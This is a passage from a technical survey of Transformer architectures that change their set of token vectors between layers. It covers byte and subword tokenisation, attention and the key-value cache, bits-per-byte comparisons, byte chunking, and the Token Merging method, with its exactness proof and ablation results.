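# Variable token sets in Transformers: adaptive tokenisation and token merging across layers

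## Tokens, positions and attention: the background

A Transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of vectors, passes it through a stack of layers in which the vectors exchange information, and outputs predictions. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and almost all large language models now descend from it. Before a Transformer processes text, a separate program called a tokeniser cuts it into *tokens*, and the network represents each token by one vector. A token can be a word, a piece of a word or a single byte. In image models it is usually a small square patch of the picture. A vector's *position* is its slot in the sequence.

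A standard Transformer splits its input into tokens once, before the first layer, and the number of vectors then stays the same through every layer. Some newer Transformers instead average similar vectors together partway through the network (merging), drop vectors, or start from bytes and group them into chunks whose length depends on the text. This section covers the facts about tokenisers and attention that explain why the architecture allows these methods and why people use them.

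### Subwords and bytes

Early neural translation systems used a fixed vocabulary of typically 30,000 to 50,000 whole words and handled words outside it poorly. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, addressed this by adapting *byte-pair encoding*, a data-compression algorithm. Their version first splits each word of a training text into characters and adds an end-of-word marker. It then repeatedly counts all adjacent pairs of symbols and fuses the most frequent pair into one new symbol wherever it occurs. The user chooses only the number of repetitions. The final vocabulary holds the original characters plus one new symbol per fusion.

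Their toy example learns from four words: *low*, *lowest*, *newer* and *wider*. With a dot marking the end of a word, the first four merges produce "r·", "lo", "low" and "er·", in that order. Several pairs tie at two occurrences, so the order is partly arbitrary. The tokeniser can now split *lower*, which is not among the four words, into "low" and "er·". It splits a word that contains none of the learned units into single characters.

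Subword tokens work well enough to have become the default, but they have drawbacks. Xue, Barua and colleagues (2021) point out in *ByT5* that a typo or a change of capitalisation can alter a word's tokens completely. The vocabulary can also take up most of a model's parameters. In mT5-Base, the multilingual subword model they started from, the tables that hold one vector per vocabulary entry have 256 million parameters, about 66% of the total.

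Their alternative was to feed in the raw bytes of the text. A byte has only 256 possible values, so the vocabulary is very small and can still encode any string, but the sequences are longer. Across the training corpus of mT5, one subword token covered 4.1 bytes on average, ranging from 2.5 in Maltese to 9.0 in Khmer. For English, Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, equate 8,192 bytes with roughly 1,792 GPT-2 tokens, or 4.6 bytes per token. At these averages, a byte-level model processes four to five times as many positions for the same text.

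### Inside one layer

Write $n$ for the number of positions and $d$ for the width of each vector (512 in the original Transformer, several thousand in large models now). The input to a layer is a matrix $X$ with $n$ rows and $d$ columns, one row per position. Attention first multiplies it by three learned matrices:

$$Q = XW_Q, \qquad K = XW_K, \qquad V = XW_V$$

Row $i$ of $Q$ is the *query* of position $i$, and the matching rows of $K$ and $V$ are its *key* and *value*. The layer then compares queries with keys by dot product and uses the result to mix the values:

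$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right), \qquad \mathrm{Attn}(X) = A\,V\,W_O$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of a query or key, and $W_O$ is a fourth learned matrix. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ stops the scores from growing too large. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. If a position has scores of 2, 1 and 0 against three keys, its weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and its output is the sum of the three values multiplied by those weights. Real layers run several such *heads* in parallel (eight in the original Transformer), each with its own smaller matrices, and add up their outputs.

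The term $M$ is the *causal mask*. A language model learns by predicting each next token, which would be trivial if it could look ahead. So $M_{ij}$ is 0 when position $j$ is at or before position $i$, and $-\infty$ otherwise. The softmax turns $-\infty$ into a weight of exactly zero.

Next comes the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a two-layer network applied to each position separately with the same weights. The original version computes $\max(0,\,xW_1+b_1)\,W_2+b_2$. Attention moves information between positions, and the MLP then transforms it.

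Both parts add their output to their input instead of replacing it. Leaving out some normalisation steps, a layer computes

$$H = X + \mathrm{Attn}(X), \qquad X_{\text{next}} = H + \mathrm{MLP}(H)$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the *residual stream*. The vector at position 7 after twenty layers is the original embedding of token 7 (the learned vector for that vocabulary entry) plus everything those layers have added there. Each position therefore has a continuous path from input to output.

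Only the mask in these formulas depends on word order. *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* (2019) proves that shuffling the input rows of a Transformer block shuffles the output rows in the same way and changes nothing else. Cirrincione (2026), in *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers*, extends the argument to all layers and concludes that such a network cannot solve any task that depends on word order.

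His proof concerns attention without a mask. Under a causal mask, the first position can attend to one vector, the second to two, and so on, which gives the model some information about order. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) reports that Haviv and colleagues successfully trained causal Transformers with no positional signal other than the mask.

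Most models still add a *positional encoding*. Vaswani and colleagues added to each embedding a vector of sines and cosines of the position's index $pos$:

$$PE_{(pos,\,2i)} = \sin\!\left(pos/10000^{2i/d}\right), \qquad PE_{(pos,\,2i+1)} = \cos\!\left(pos/10000^{2i/d}\right)$$

"Attention Is All You Need" reports nearly identical results with sinusoidal position encodings and with a learned table of one vector per index. Many current models use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its index, so that their dot product depends on how far apart the two positions are.

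### Any number of vectors will do

The sizes of the learned matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$, $W_O$ and the two MLP matrices depend only on vector widths. For example, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are $d \times d_k$. The one exception among the learned parameters is a table of positions, which has a row for each index and so limits the sequence length. The sequence length $n$ appears in the shapes of $Q$, $K$, $V$ and $A$, but the network computes these afresh for every input. Without a learned position table, the same trained layer can therefore accept ten vectors or ten thousand, though whether it works well at lengths far from those in its training has to be tested. *Token Merging* (2022) relies on this property to speed up image models by reducing the number of vectors between layers.

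The formula also allows queries and keys to come from different positions. With $m$ queries and $n$ keys, $A$ is an $m \times n$ table and the layer returns $m$ vectors. Some layers of the original translation model worked this way, taking queries from the translation in progress and keys and values from the source sentence. Each layer therefore has a *processed set*, the positions that produce queries and get updated, and a *readable set*, the positions that supply keys and values.

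In an ordinary language model, both sets contain every position at every layer, and the mask limits which positions can attend to which. Models keep every position because the sum $X + \mathrm{Attn}(X)$ needs an input row for every output row, and because training requires a prediction after every token, so the last layer needs a vector for each. The layers in between can still use fewer vectors, provided that a later step restores the full set before the model makes its predictions.

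Text generation builds in the same assumption. A model first runs the whole prompt through all its layers (the *prefill*), then produces one token at a time. Because of the causal mask, a later token can never change the keys and values of an earlier one, so the model can keep them in memory. This is the *key-value cache*. For the newest position $t$, as *DropKV* (2026) sets it out, the layer computes one new query, key and value, appends the last two to the cache, and evaluates

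$$a_t^\top = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(q_t^\top K_{1:t}^\top/\sqrt{d_k}\right)V_{1:t}$$

*Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) reports that, for a model with $N$ layers and $L$ tokens so far, the computation for each new token falls from order $NL^2$ to order $NL$.

But the cache is large. By the arithmetic in *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, part of the online guide *How To Scale Your Model*, a model with 64 layers and a width of 8,192 needs 8 GiB for a context of 8,192 tokens, even at one byte per stored number. That is 1 MiB per token. The usual cache is a regular block that holds the same token positions at every layer.

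### What length costs

Attention compares every query with every key, so for $n$ tokens of width $d$ it does work proportional to $n^2 d$ in each layer. Halving the number of tokens cuts that work to a quarter, which is the main reason people want shorter sequences inside the network. The saving for a whole model is smaller, because the MLP and the matrix multiplications that produce queries, keys and values grow only in proportion to $n$, and at moderate lengths they account for most of the computation.

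The guide's operation counts make this exact. For a typical layer, whose MLP is four times as wide as the vectors, the quadratic part equals $n/(8d)$ times the rest. Total work is then proportional to $n\,(1 + n/8d)$. For a width of 4,096 that gives:

| Positions | Quadratic part relative to the rest | Total work left after halving the positions |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.06 | 49% |
| 8,192 | 0.25 | 45% |
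| 32,768 | 1 | 38% |
| 262,144 | 8 | 28% |

Halving the number of positions saves at least half the computation in every row, and the saving approaches three quarters only for very long inputs. The cache shrinks by half at any input length.

The quadratic part becomes significant at much shorter sequence lengths in narrow models, and byte models reach those lengths sooner because the same text makes a longer sequence. Hwang and colleagues trained a 760-million-parameter Transformer on subword tokens that needed 0.42 billion operations per byte of text. A plain byte-level Transformer with full attention over 8,192 bytes needed 0.95 billion, although it had only about 210 million parameters. Its width was 1,024, so $n/8d$ equals 1, and about half of its operations went into comparing bytes with each other.

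### Bits per byte

The losses of a subword model and a byte model can't be compared directly to judge whether the extra computation improves predictions. A language model's loss is its average *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what came next. A subword model's loss is averaged over tokens and a byte model's over bytes, and a token is harder to predict than a byte.

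The usual remedy is to add up the loss over the whole text and divide by the number of bytes, which is the same for everyone. *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (2019) rests the conversion on the observation that the amount of information in a test set does not depend on how one segments it. With the loss in natural-log units, the formula, as in *SpaceByte* (2024), is

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{N_{\text{tokens}}}{N_{\text{bytes}}} \times \frac{\text{loss per token}}{\ln 2}$$

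Lower is better. For a byte model the first fraction is 1. The subword model of Hwang and colleagues scored 0.756 bits per byte, and at 4.6 bytes per token that corresponds to a loss of about 2.4 per token. Their full-attention byte model scored 0.845, so it cost more than twice as much per byte and still predicted worse. (There is a small wrinkle in the conversion. Several token sequences can usually spell the same string, and the formula counts only the one the tokeniser produces, so it slightly understates how well a subword model predicts the text.)

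More recent results are more favourable to bytes. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, trained byte and subword models across a range of sizes, with a training schedule and extra embeddings suited to bytes. Three in four of their layers used an alternative to standard attention that needs less compute, which reduces the extra compute required for longer sequences. The byte models had lower bits per byte at equal parameter counts, but the subword models always did better at equal training compute. Running a subword model's layers four times with shared weights closed most of the gap, which suggests that much of the byte models' advantage at a given size came from the extra computation. The byte models seem to have a clearer advantage in spelling, scoring above 99% at every size on CUTE, a test of word manipulation, against 70% to 81% for the subword models.

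*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that bits per byte depends on the tokeniser, although many papers describe it as independent. The paper shows this using untrained models that spread their probability evenly over the vocabulary. Such a model scores the base-2 logarithm of its vocabulary size, divided by the average number of bytes per token. An untrained byte model therefore gets 8 bits per byte, while one with GPT-2's 50,257 tokens gets about 3.4 on English at the ratio above. On English web text, untrained models score best with a vocabulary of around 24,000 tokens.

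That head start does not carry over to trained models in any simple way. Bits per byte accurately measures compression, or how much space the tokeniser and model together would need to store the text, but it is a poor proxy for ability. Schaeffer and Koyejo compared bits per byte with scores on four benchmarks for models that shared a 24-layer design and a stream of training documents but used 85 different tokenisers. The strongest correlation was −0.30, on grade-school mathematics problems, and the correlation on a grammar test was +0.02. Some of that weakness is noise, since benchmark scores varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much across tokenisers as between repeated runs.

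## What it means for the attended positions to change between layers

Several different designs break the rule that every layer updates and can read every position. Describing them all as "attending to fewer tokens" leaves unclear which part of the computation each one changes.

### Definitions

Let the input have $N$ units (word pieces, bytes or image patches, whatever the first layer receives). Four quantities describe layer $\ell$:

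- $n_\ell$, the number of vectors that exist when the layer begins.
- $P_\ell$, the processed set.
- $R_\ell$, the readable set, which includes a position if at least one query can attend to it. $R_\ell(i)$ is the part open to query $i$ alone.
- $S_\ell$, the provenance matrix, with a row for each current vector and a column for each original unit. Entry $(i,j)$ is the share of unit $j$ in vector $i$.

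In a standard Transformer, $n_\ell = N$ and $S_\ell$ is the identity matrix. Under the causal mask, $R_\ell(i)$ is the set of positions $1$ to $i$ at every layer.

*Token Transforming* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) expresses any reduction step in an image model as $Y = WX$, where $X$ holds the old vectors and $Y$ the smaller number of new ones. The step also multiplies the provenance matrix by $W$, so $S_{\text{new}} = W S_{\text{old}}$. When a layer prunes, each row of $W$ has a single 1, because each surviving vector is a copy of one old vector. When it merges, a row can have several nonzero entries, but each column has only one, because each old vector joins one group. The paper proposes a more general step in which one old vector can contribute to several new ones.

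A five-token example in *MergeTok* (2026), a paper on image tokenisers, puts the first two tokens in one group, the next two in another and the last in a third. If merging takes plain averages, the result is

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

If a later layer prunes the third vector, the matrix loses its last row, its fifth column becomes all zeros, and no vector represents token 5 any more. To unmerge the tokens, a second matrix with a single 1 in each row copies each merged vector back to the positions it came from. The copies within a group are identical, so this restores the length of the sequence but not the differences between tokens 1 and 2.

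This matrix records only which vectors the architecture explicitly combined. Attention also moves information between positions, so a vector whose row contains only token 5 may well carry content from token 2.

### Four ways for the set to change

With these definitions, "the set changes" can mean any of the following.

- **Fewer vectors exist** ($n_{\ell+1} < n_\ell$). Pruning does this by deletion, and Token Merging by averaging similar vectors.
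- **Fewer vectors get updated** ($P_\ell$ shrinks). In Mixture-of-Depths, for example, some vectors bypass a layer unchanged and rejoin the sequence afterwards.
- **Fewer positions can be read** ($R_\ell$ shrinks). Deleting entries from the key-value cache has this effect.
- **Each vector stands for more input** (the rows of $S_\ell$ fill up). Merging does this to the vectors themselves. Dynamic Memory Compression does it to the cache, by merging stored entries.

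The set of tokens a layer processes and the set it can attend to often shrink together, but recent large models separate them. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 40 layers. The lower 20 process the whole prompt, while the upper 20 process only its most recent stretch and the tokens the model generates. The upper layers can still attend to the whole prompt, because each one computes its long-range keys and values from the output of layer 20, using its own learned matrices. Layer 30, for example, can attend to an early prompt token even though it doesn't compute a hidden vector for that token. This works because a model answering a prompt needs a prediction only after the last prompt token, and it cuts the computation for a long prompt nearly in half.

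The company's preceding model has a different mismatch. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), every token still has its own query, but the model compresses the cache so that each stored entry covers a block of $m$ tokens. The queries and cache entries therefore need separate provenance matrices. In one of the model's two kinds of attention layer, each entry draws on $2m$ tokens and shares half of them with the neighbouring entry, so most tokens contribute to two entries. The weights also differ between the channels of the vector, so a single number per token is only a summary. A query can attend only to compressed entries for complete blocks and cannot reach the other tokens of its own block this way, so the model adds a window of recent uncompressed entries.

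### Fixed or adaptive, restored or not

A scheme can depend on the input in how many vectors it keeps, in which ones it keeps, or in both. Zeng and colleagues by default keep a preset 70% of the vectors at each reduction step, but choose them by how much attention each one receives from the others in that particular image. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* also combines fixed and input-dependent choices. Each layer has one of three fixed modes: it computes its own long-range cache and selects entries from it, reuses an earlier layer's cache but makes a new selection, or reuses both the cache and the selection. The selected entries depend on the query. The provenance matrix of a fully fixed scheme can be written down before seeing any text, whereas that of an adaptive scheme must be recorded for every input.

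Whether a model must return to full length before its output depends on the task. An image classifier gives one answer per image, so its sequence can stay short. A model that labels every patch needs a vector for each one, so for such tasks Zeng and colleagues add a recovery step that gives each original token the transformed vector nearest to it. Language models that merge or chunk tokens also need such a step, at least during training.

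### Cases that test the definitions

**Padding masks.** Hardware processes texts in batches of equal length, so shorter texts get filler at the end. A mask of $-\infty$, like the causal one, hides the filler. The filler positions exist and use up computation, but they correspond to no input unit, and the same mask applies at every layer. None of the sets changes between layers. (*DeepSeek-V4* uses the same device inside its compression step, where the first block has no predecessor to overlap with.)

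**Sliding windows.** Each query can attend only to the last $w$ positions, so $R_\ell(i)$ is small, but every position lies in some query's window. If all layers use the same window, the attended positions don't change between layers. Information from outside a query's window can still reach it through intermediate positions over several layers. For a byte model with two stacked layers and a 64-byte window, Maliyawala and Lisal (2026), in *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data*, calculate that information can come from up to 127 bytes back. In deep models the practical reach seems to be much shorter than the theoretical one. Rebuilding the window caches of *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* exactly would require rerunning one window of tokens per layer, but DeepSeek found that rerunning a single window in total did negligible harm.

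Sparse attention, the case most easily confused with token reduction, removes no tokens. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a small scoring module, the indexer, compares the current token with every earlier one, and the layer attends only to the highest-scoring entries. Every token keeps its vector and still issues a query, and every entry stays in the cache. Only $R_\ell(i)$ shrinks, to 2,048 entries per query, and the next query may select different ones. The indexer still has to scan the full readable set. *Multi-layer Indexer* (Dilbaz, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) reports that at a context of 128,000 tokens this scan takes two thirds of the attention time in a layer.

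A useful test is whether another query could still attend to the position. In *A Survey on Large Language Model Acceleration based on KV Cache Management*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) similarly distinguish methods that permanently evict cache entries from methods that select from a complete cache. They warn that permanent eviction can hurt performance on tasks such as finding a single fact in a long document, because the model may discard an entry that it later needs.

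Sparse attention makes the attended positions vary by layer in a weaker sense. Dilbaz and colleagues compared the selections of consecutive layers on government reports and found a Jaccard overlap (entries in both selections divided by entries in either) of about 0.42 in DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.26 in GLM-5, another large model with the same mechanism. With 2,048 entries per selection, consecutive layers therefore share roughly 1,200 and 850 entries, respectively. Much of the difference seems unnecessary, because when they made layers reuse an earlier layer's selection without retraining, scores on long-context tests stayed within a few points of those from an existing method that also reuses selections.

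A softmax gives every finite score a positive weight, so a position with a weight of 0.0001 is still in the readable set. *EntmaxKV* (Duarte, Couceiro and Treviso, 2026) proves a bound on how much removing positions can change the output. If the dropped positions have total weight $\delta$, no value vector is longer than $B$, and the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to 1, the output moves by at most $2B\delta$. This is because the full output is $(1-\delta)$ times the new output plus $\delta$ times the weighted average of the dropped values, so the two outputs differ by $\delta$ times the difference between two vectors of length at most $B$.

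Duarte and colleagues work with *entmax*, a replacement for softmax that can produce exact zeros. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives the last key a weight of about 0.09. Entmax with $\alpha = 1.5$ gives weights of about 0.83, 0.17 and exactly 0, so deleting the last key would leave that query's output unchanged. The position remains readable, however, because the zero applies only to this query, and the next query may give the same position a large weight.

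**Heads that keep different tokens.** *SelKV* (2026) compresses the cache once, after the model has read the prompt, and can keep either one set of tokens for all heads or a separate set for each. In the per-head version, each head $h$ has its own readable set $R_\ell^h$, and a position becomes unreadable at layer $\ell$ only when no head has kept it. The processed set does not change, because the method affects only stored keys and values. Some per-head methods, such as *KVCompose* (2025), pack different heads' tokens into shared cache slots. Slot 12 may hold token 40 for one head and token 95 for another, so no single provenance matrix describes the layer.

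### Pooling every k tokens

The simplest way to shorten a sequence doesn't depend on its content. *Funnel-Transformer* (Dai, Lai and colleagues, 2020) divides a text model into blocks of layers and averages neighbouring vectors in pairs between blocks. A model with three blocks of six layers takes about as much computation as $6 + 6/2 + 6/4 = 10.5$ full-length layers, and it clearly outperformed a standard 12-layer model of the same width.

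The layer just after each pooling step takes its queries from the pooled sequence and its keys and values from the unpooled one. If 512 vectors come in, the layer has 256 queries that attend to 512 positions, so the set of positions being updated shrinks one layer before the set being attended to. Dai and colleagues chose this so that attention, not just averaging, could determine what each pooled vector contains. When a task needs an output for every token, the model repeats each final vector (four times, with three blocks) and adds the full-length vectors from the end of the first block. It skips this step for classification.

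*MEGABYTE* (Yu, Simig and colleagues, 2023) applies fixed grouping to bytes. It concatenates the embeddings of every $P$ bytes, so each chunk's vector is $P$ times as wide and keeps all the information in those embeddings. A large network processes the chunks, and a small one then predicts the bytes inside each chunk. For $T$ bytes, attention makes on the order of $(T/P)^2$ comparisons between chunks and $TP$ within them. With 8,192 bytes and chunks of 8, that is about 1.1 million comparisons, compared with 67 million for full attention over the bytes.

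One weakness of fixed chunks is that they split the same word differently depending on where it starts. Yu and colleagues also found that the loss rises towards the end of each chunk, where the prediction depends more on the small network.

The clearest evidence that boundary placement affects performance comes from two byte models that Hwang and colleagues trained with the same layers, 850 million parameters each and the same average of six bytes per chunk. One cut the text every six bytes and the other cut at spaces and similar characters. The model that cut at spaces matched a subword Transformer that used the same compute, while the fixed-length model did much worse. Since the average chunk length was equal, the difference must come from where the boundaries fell.

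Maliyawala and Lisal found a smaller penalty in a different comparison. They trained a byte model with fixed four-byte chunks and a subword model, each with about 350 million parameters, on the same 10 billion bytes in the same order. The byte model scored 0.963 bits per byte against the subword model's 0.916, which is 5.2% worse, and it was 9.3% worse on code. The gap was more than twice as large after 2 billion bytes, so it may still have been shrinking when training ended, but they trained each model only once. After equal fine-tuning, the byte model did better on a test of character manipulation, at 53.7% against 40.0%.

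### From bytes to chunks and back

Newer models keep this hierarchical shape but let the text determine the boundaries. *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024) does so with variable-length chunks whose bytes it pools by attention, and H-Net, the main model of Hwang and colleagues, with boundaries that it learns during training. The one-stage H-Net, at about 4.8 bytes per chunk, works like this:

> 8,192 byte vectors → four byte-level layers → keep only the vectors at predicted boundaries → about 1,700 chunk vectors → 22 Transformer layers → repeat each chunk vector until the next boundary → add the byte vectors saved before the cut → 8,192 byte vectors → four byte-level layers → a prediction of the next byte at every position

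Inside the 22 middle layers, the processed and readable sets contain only chunks. On the way in, the model copies one byte vector per chunk and drops the rest, which is pruning by the definitions above. On the way out, it uses a different map that copies each chunk vector to a whole run of bytes. If $b_k$ is 1 at a boundary and 0 elsewhere, byte $t$ receives chunk number $b_1 + \dots + b_t$. A kept vector can represent more than its own byte because the byte-level layers have already gathered information from its neighbours. The provenance matrix does not include this earlier mixing.

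Such a model must also avoid seeing the bytes it has to predict. Across the whole family, a chunk vector created at byte $i$ may depend only on bytes up to $i$, and the vector restored at that byte may depend only on chunks created so far (Neitemeier, Serra and colleagues, 2026, *SOMBRERO*). Fixed-chunk models meet this condition by delaying the large network's output by one full chunk.

The table compares the schemes. A dash means no change from an ordinary Transformer.

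| Scheme | Vectors that exist | Processed set | Readable set | Input per vector | Depends on content? | Full length restored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding mask | — | — | — | — | no | not needed |
| Sliding window | — | — | smaller per query | — | no | not needed |
| Sparse attention | — | — | smaller per query | — | yes | not needed |
| Softmax weight near zero | — | — | — | — | yes | not needed |
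| Heads keeping different tokens | — | — | smaller, differs by head | — | yes | no |
| Compressed cache entries | — | — | fewer entries | more, in the cache only | blocks no, selection yes | not needed |
| Prompt tokens that stop halfway | fewer | fewer | — | — | no | not needed |
| Layer skipping | — | fewer | depends on the design | — | yes | vectors rejoin |
| Pruning between layers | fewer | fewer | fewer | — | usually | if the task needs it |
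| Merging between layers | fewer | fewer | fewer | more | usually | if the task needs it |
| Pooling every two vectors | fewer | fewer | fewer, one layer later | twice as much per step | no | if the task needs it |
| Fixed byte chunks | fewer | fewer | fewer | $P$ bytes | no | yes |
| Predicted byte chunks | fewer | fewer | fewer | varies | yes | yes |

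## Merging similar tokens between layers

Neighbouring patches of a photograph often look alike, so a Transformer that processes a dozen patches of the same sky repeats much of the same computation. *Token Merging* (ToMe), a 2022 method from researchers at Georgia Tech and Meta AI, averages the vectors of similar patches, merging a few in every layer. It works on image models that are already trained and adds no learned parameters. Most later merging methods modify it.

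### The procedure

ToMe merges vectors in the middle of each layer, between attention and the MLP. By then attention has moved information between the vectors, including those about to merge, and has computed the keys that ToMe uses to measure similarity. Comparing the vectors themselves works less well. In a common image model of width 768, a vector has room for every raw pixel value of a 16 × 16 colour patch, so two vectors can differ in details that don't affect the network's output. Keys are summaries that the network already uses for comparisons. ToMe averages them over the attention heads and computes the cosine similarity between the averages.

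The matching has to be fast, because it runs in every layer. ToMe does it in five steps:

1. Deal the vectors alternately into two sets, A and B.
2. For each vector in A, find the vector in B with the most similar key.
3. Keep the $r$ most similar of these pairs and ignore the others.
4. Average the vectors that a kept pair connects.
5. Join what is left of A and B into one sequence again.

With six vectors, set A holds vectors 1, 3 and 5, and set B holds 2, 4 and 6. If vector 1 matches vector 2 with similarity 0.95, vector 3 also matches vector 2 with 0.90, and vector 5 matches vector 6 with 0.60, then ToMe with $r = 2$ selects the first two pairs. It merges vectors 1, 2 and 3 into one, leaving four vectors.

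The average in step 4 weights each vector by its *size*, the number of original patches it contains. If a vector of size 3 merges with one of size 1, the weights are 3/4 and 1/4, so each of the four patches counts equally. Every row of the provenance matrix therefore stays a plain average of the patches in its group.

The standard test case is ViT-L/16, an image classifier with 24 layers. It cuts a picture of 224 × 224 pixels into 14 × 14 = 196 patches and adds a *class token*, an extra vector that many such models use for the final prediction, for a total of 197 vectors. If ToMe merges 8 vectors per layer, 13 remain after 23 layers. In the last layer, A holds seven of these, including the class token, which ToMe never merges into another vector. Only six can therefore merge, which leaves 7 vectors instead of the 197 − 24 × 8 = 5 that would remain if every layer merged 8.

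Summed over the 24 layers, attention processes 2,520 vectors instead of 4,728 (53%), and the MLPs process about 49% of their original number. This is consistent with the measured drop from 61.6 billion to 31.0 billion operations per image. At this short length, the quadratic part of attention is only about 3% of the work, so the saving comes almost entirely from having fewer vectors to transform.

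Merging removes the same number of tokens from every image, and only the choice of tokens depends on the content, so images can still be processed in batches. Some earlier pruning methods removed a different number from each image, which prevented batching.

### When merging is exact

A merged vector creates a problem in the next layer. Two similar vectors used to contribute two terms to the softmax, and now there is only one, so the group receives too little attention. ToMe corrects for this by adding the logarithm of each vector's size $s$ to the scores, which it calls *proportional attention*:

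$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}} + \log s\right)$$

With this term, merging two identical vectors changes nothing at all. The proof is short. Write $a_{ij}$ for the score of query $i$ against key $j$. Since $e^{a + \log s} = s\,e^{a}$, the output for query $i$ is

$$o_i = \frac{\sum_j s_j\, e^{a_{ij}}\, v_j}{\sum_j s_j\, e^{a_{ij}}}$$

If vectors 1 and 2 are identical, they have the same key and value, so $a_{i1} = a_{i2}$ and $v_1 = v_2$. Their terms add up to $(s_1 + s_2)\,e^{a_{i1}} v_1$ in the numerator and $(s_1 + s_2)\,e^{a_{i1}}$ in the denominator. The merged vector is their average, so it has the same key and value, and its size is $s_1 + s_2$. It therefore contributes the same sums, and $o_i$ doesn't change.

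The merged vector's own query also matches the queries of the two originals, so its output equals the output that each of them would have had. The MLP treats each position separately and preserves the equality. The same argument then applies to the next layer, and so on to the end. (A model that averages all its final vectors must weight that average by size too.)

For example, suppose a query has scores of 1, 1 and 0 against three keys, and the first two keys are identical. Together those two receive $2e/(2e+1) = 0.845$ of the attention. Merging them leaves scores of 1 and 0. Without the correction, the merged vector gets only $e/(e+1) = 0.731$, and the weight of the third vector rises from 0.155 to 0.269. With the correction, the merged vector's score is $1 + \log 2 = 1.693$, and its weight is 0.845 again.

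### What breaks the proof

Real vectors are rarely identical. If the two scores are 2 and 0 instead of 1 and 1, and the third is still 0, the pair receives 0.893 of the attention before merging, and most of that goes to the first vector. The average key has a score of 1, so the merged vector receives only 0.845, and the query gets an even mixture of both values. When two vectors of equal size have different scores, merging always reduces their combined weight, because the exponential function is convex. The MLP adds a second error because it is nonlinear, so its output for an average generally differs from the average of its outputs.

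Rotary position encoding breaks the proof even for vectors with identical content. Because the rotation depends on the index, the same vector at positions 3 and 9 has two different keys as far as any query is concerned, and the merged vector can have only one index. Lan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Sequential Computation in Transformer Language Models*, derive a bound on the damage for a single score. If merging shortens the distance between a query $q$ and a key $k$ by $\delta$ positions, the score changes by at most

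$$2\,\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k\rVert \max_m \left|\sin(\delta\,\omega_m/2)\right|$$

where $\omega_m$ is the rotation per position in the $m$-th pair of channels. A pair that turns by one radian per position allows a change of up to 0.96 times the product of the two lengths after a shift of a single position. A pair that turns by 0.01 radians allows a change of 0.01. Absolute position encodings, which the first image Transformers used, don't cause this problem, because they are part of the vector itself. Two vectors that are identical under that scheme are identical in position information too.

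Merging causes more problems under the causal mask of a language model. In *the cat chased the dog*, both copies of *the* start as the same embedding, but the first can attend only to itself and the second to four positions, so their vectors differ after one layer. Even if they stayed identical and were merged, a query at *cat* should attend only to the first copy. If its scores are 1 for *the* and 0 for itself, the correct weight on *the* is 0.731, and the $\log 2$ term would raise it to 0.845. For a query at *dog*, which comes after both copies, the $\log 2$ term is correct, so no single size is right for both queries. The model must also predict *cat* after the first copy and *dog* after the second, but one merged vector can give only one prediction.

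### The evidence from 2022 and 2023

Experiments are needed to tell whether the errors are tolerable in practice. The main ablations in *Token Merging* used a ViT-L/16 that, before merging, classified 85.96% of ImageNet pictures correctly among 1,000 categories. Merging 8 vectors per layer without retraining roughly doubled its speed, from 93 to 183 pictures per second. Each ablation varied one design choice in this setup.

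| Design choice | ToMe's version | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| What to compare | keys: 84.25% | queries: 84.04%; values: 83.80%; whole vectors: 83.70% |
| How to split A and B | alternately: 84.25% | at random: 83.80%; first half against second half: 81.07% |
| How to combine | size-weighted average: 84.25% | plain average: 83.57%; keep one vector of each group: 81.01% |
| How to shorten | matching: 84.25% | k-means clustering: 80.29%; prune at random: 79.22%; prune what receives little attention: 79.48% |

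Merging therefore lost 1.7 points and pruning about 6.5, at the same number of vectors. Clustering did only slightly better than pruning. It doesn't limit group size, so dissimilar vectors can end up in the same group, whereas matching leaves most vectors unmerged in any given layer.

The five-point gap between merging and pruning comes from a harsh test, in which a network loses 98% of its vectors without having been trained for it. The gap disappeared when the networks were trained with the reduction in place. On DeiT-S, a smaller classifier that scores 79.8% without reduction, merging reached 79.4% and the best pruning methods 79.3% with a similar amount of computation. Merging also made training 1.5 times faster, whereas the pruning methods had to keep the removed vectors behind a mask during training.

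Merging reduced accuracy less in large models than in small ones. At about twice the speed and without retraining, a 12-layer model lost 4.2 points, while a 24-layer model on larger images lost 0.3, probably because a deeper network spreads the same total reduction over more, smaller steps. Audio was harder. The mean average precision of a 12-layer sound classifier fell from 47.3 to 43.1, and the model recovered most of that loss only with training.

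The exactness proof guarantees that the $\log s$ correction is right for identical vectors, but not that it helps when the vectors differ and the network has learned to cope with missing ones. The 84.25% in the table comes from attention *without* the $\log s$ term, and adding the term lowered it to 83.84%. In a model with ordinary supervised training, the term raised accuracy from 82.15% to 83.51%. The first model was pretrained with *masked autoencoding*, which hides most patches of each picture and has the network reconstruct them. Its layers had therefore learned from small and changing sets of patches, in which the number of vectors for a region of sky was a poor guide to how much sky there was. The researchers think this probably caused the difference, which vanished once they trained the model with merging.

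### Protecting distinct vectors and keeping the grid

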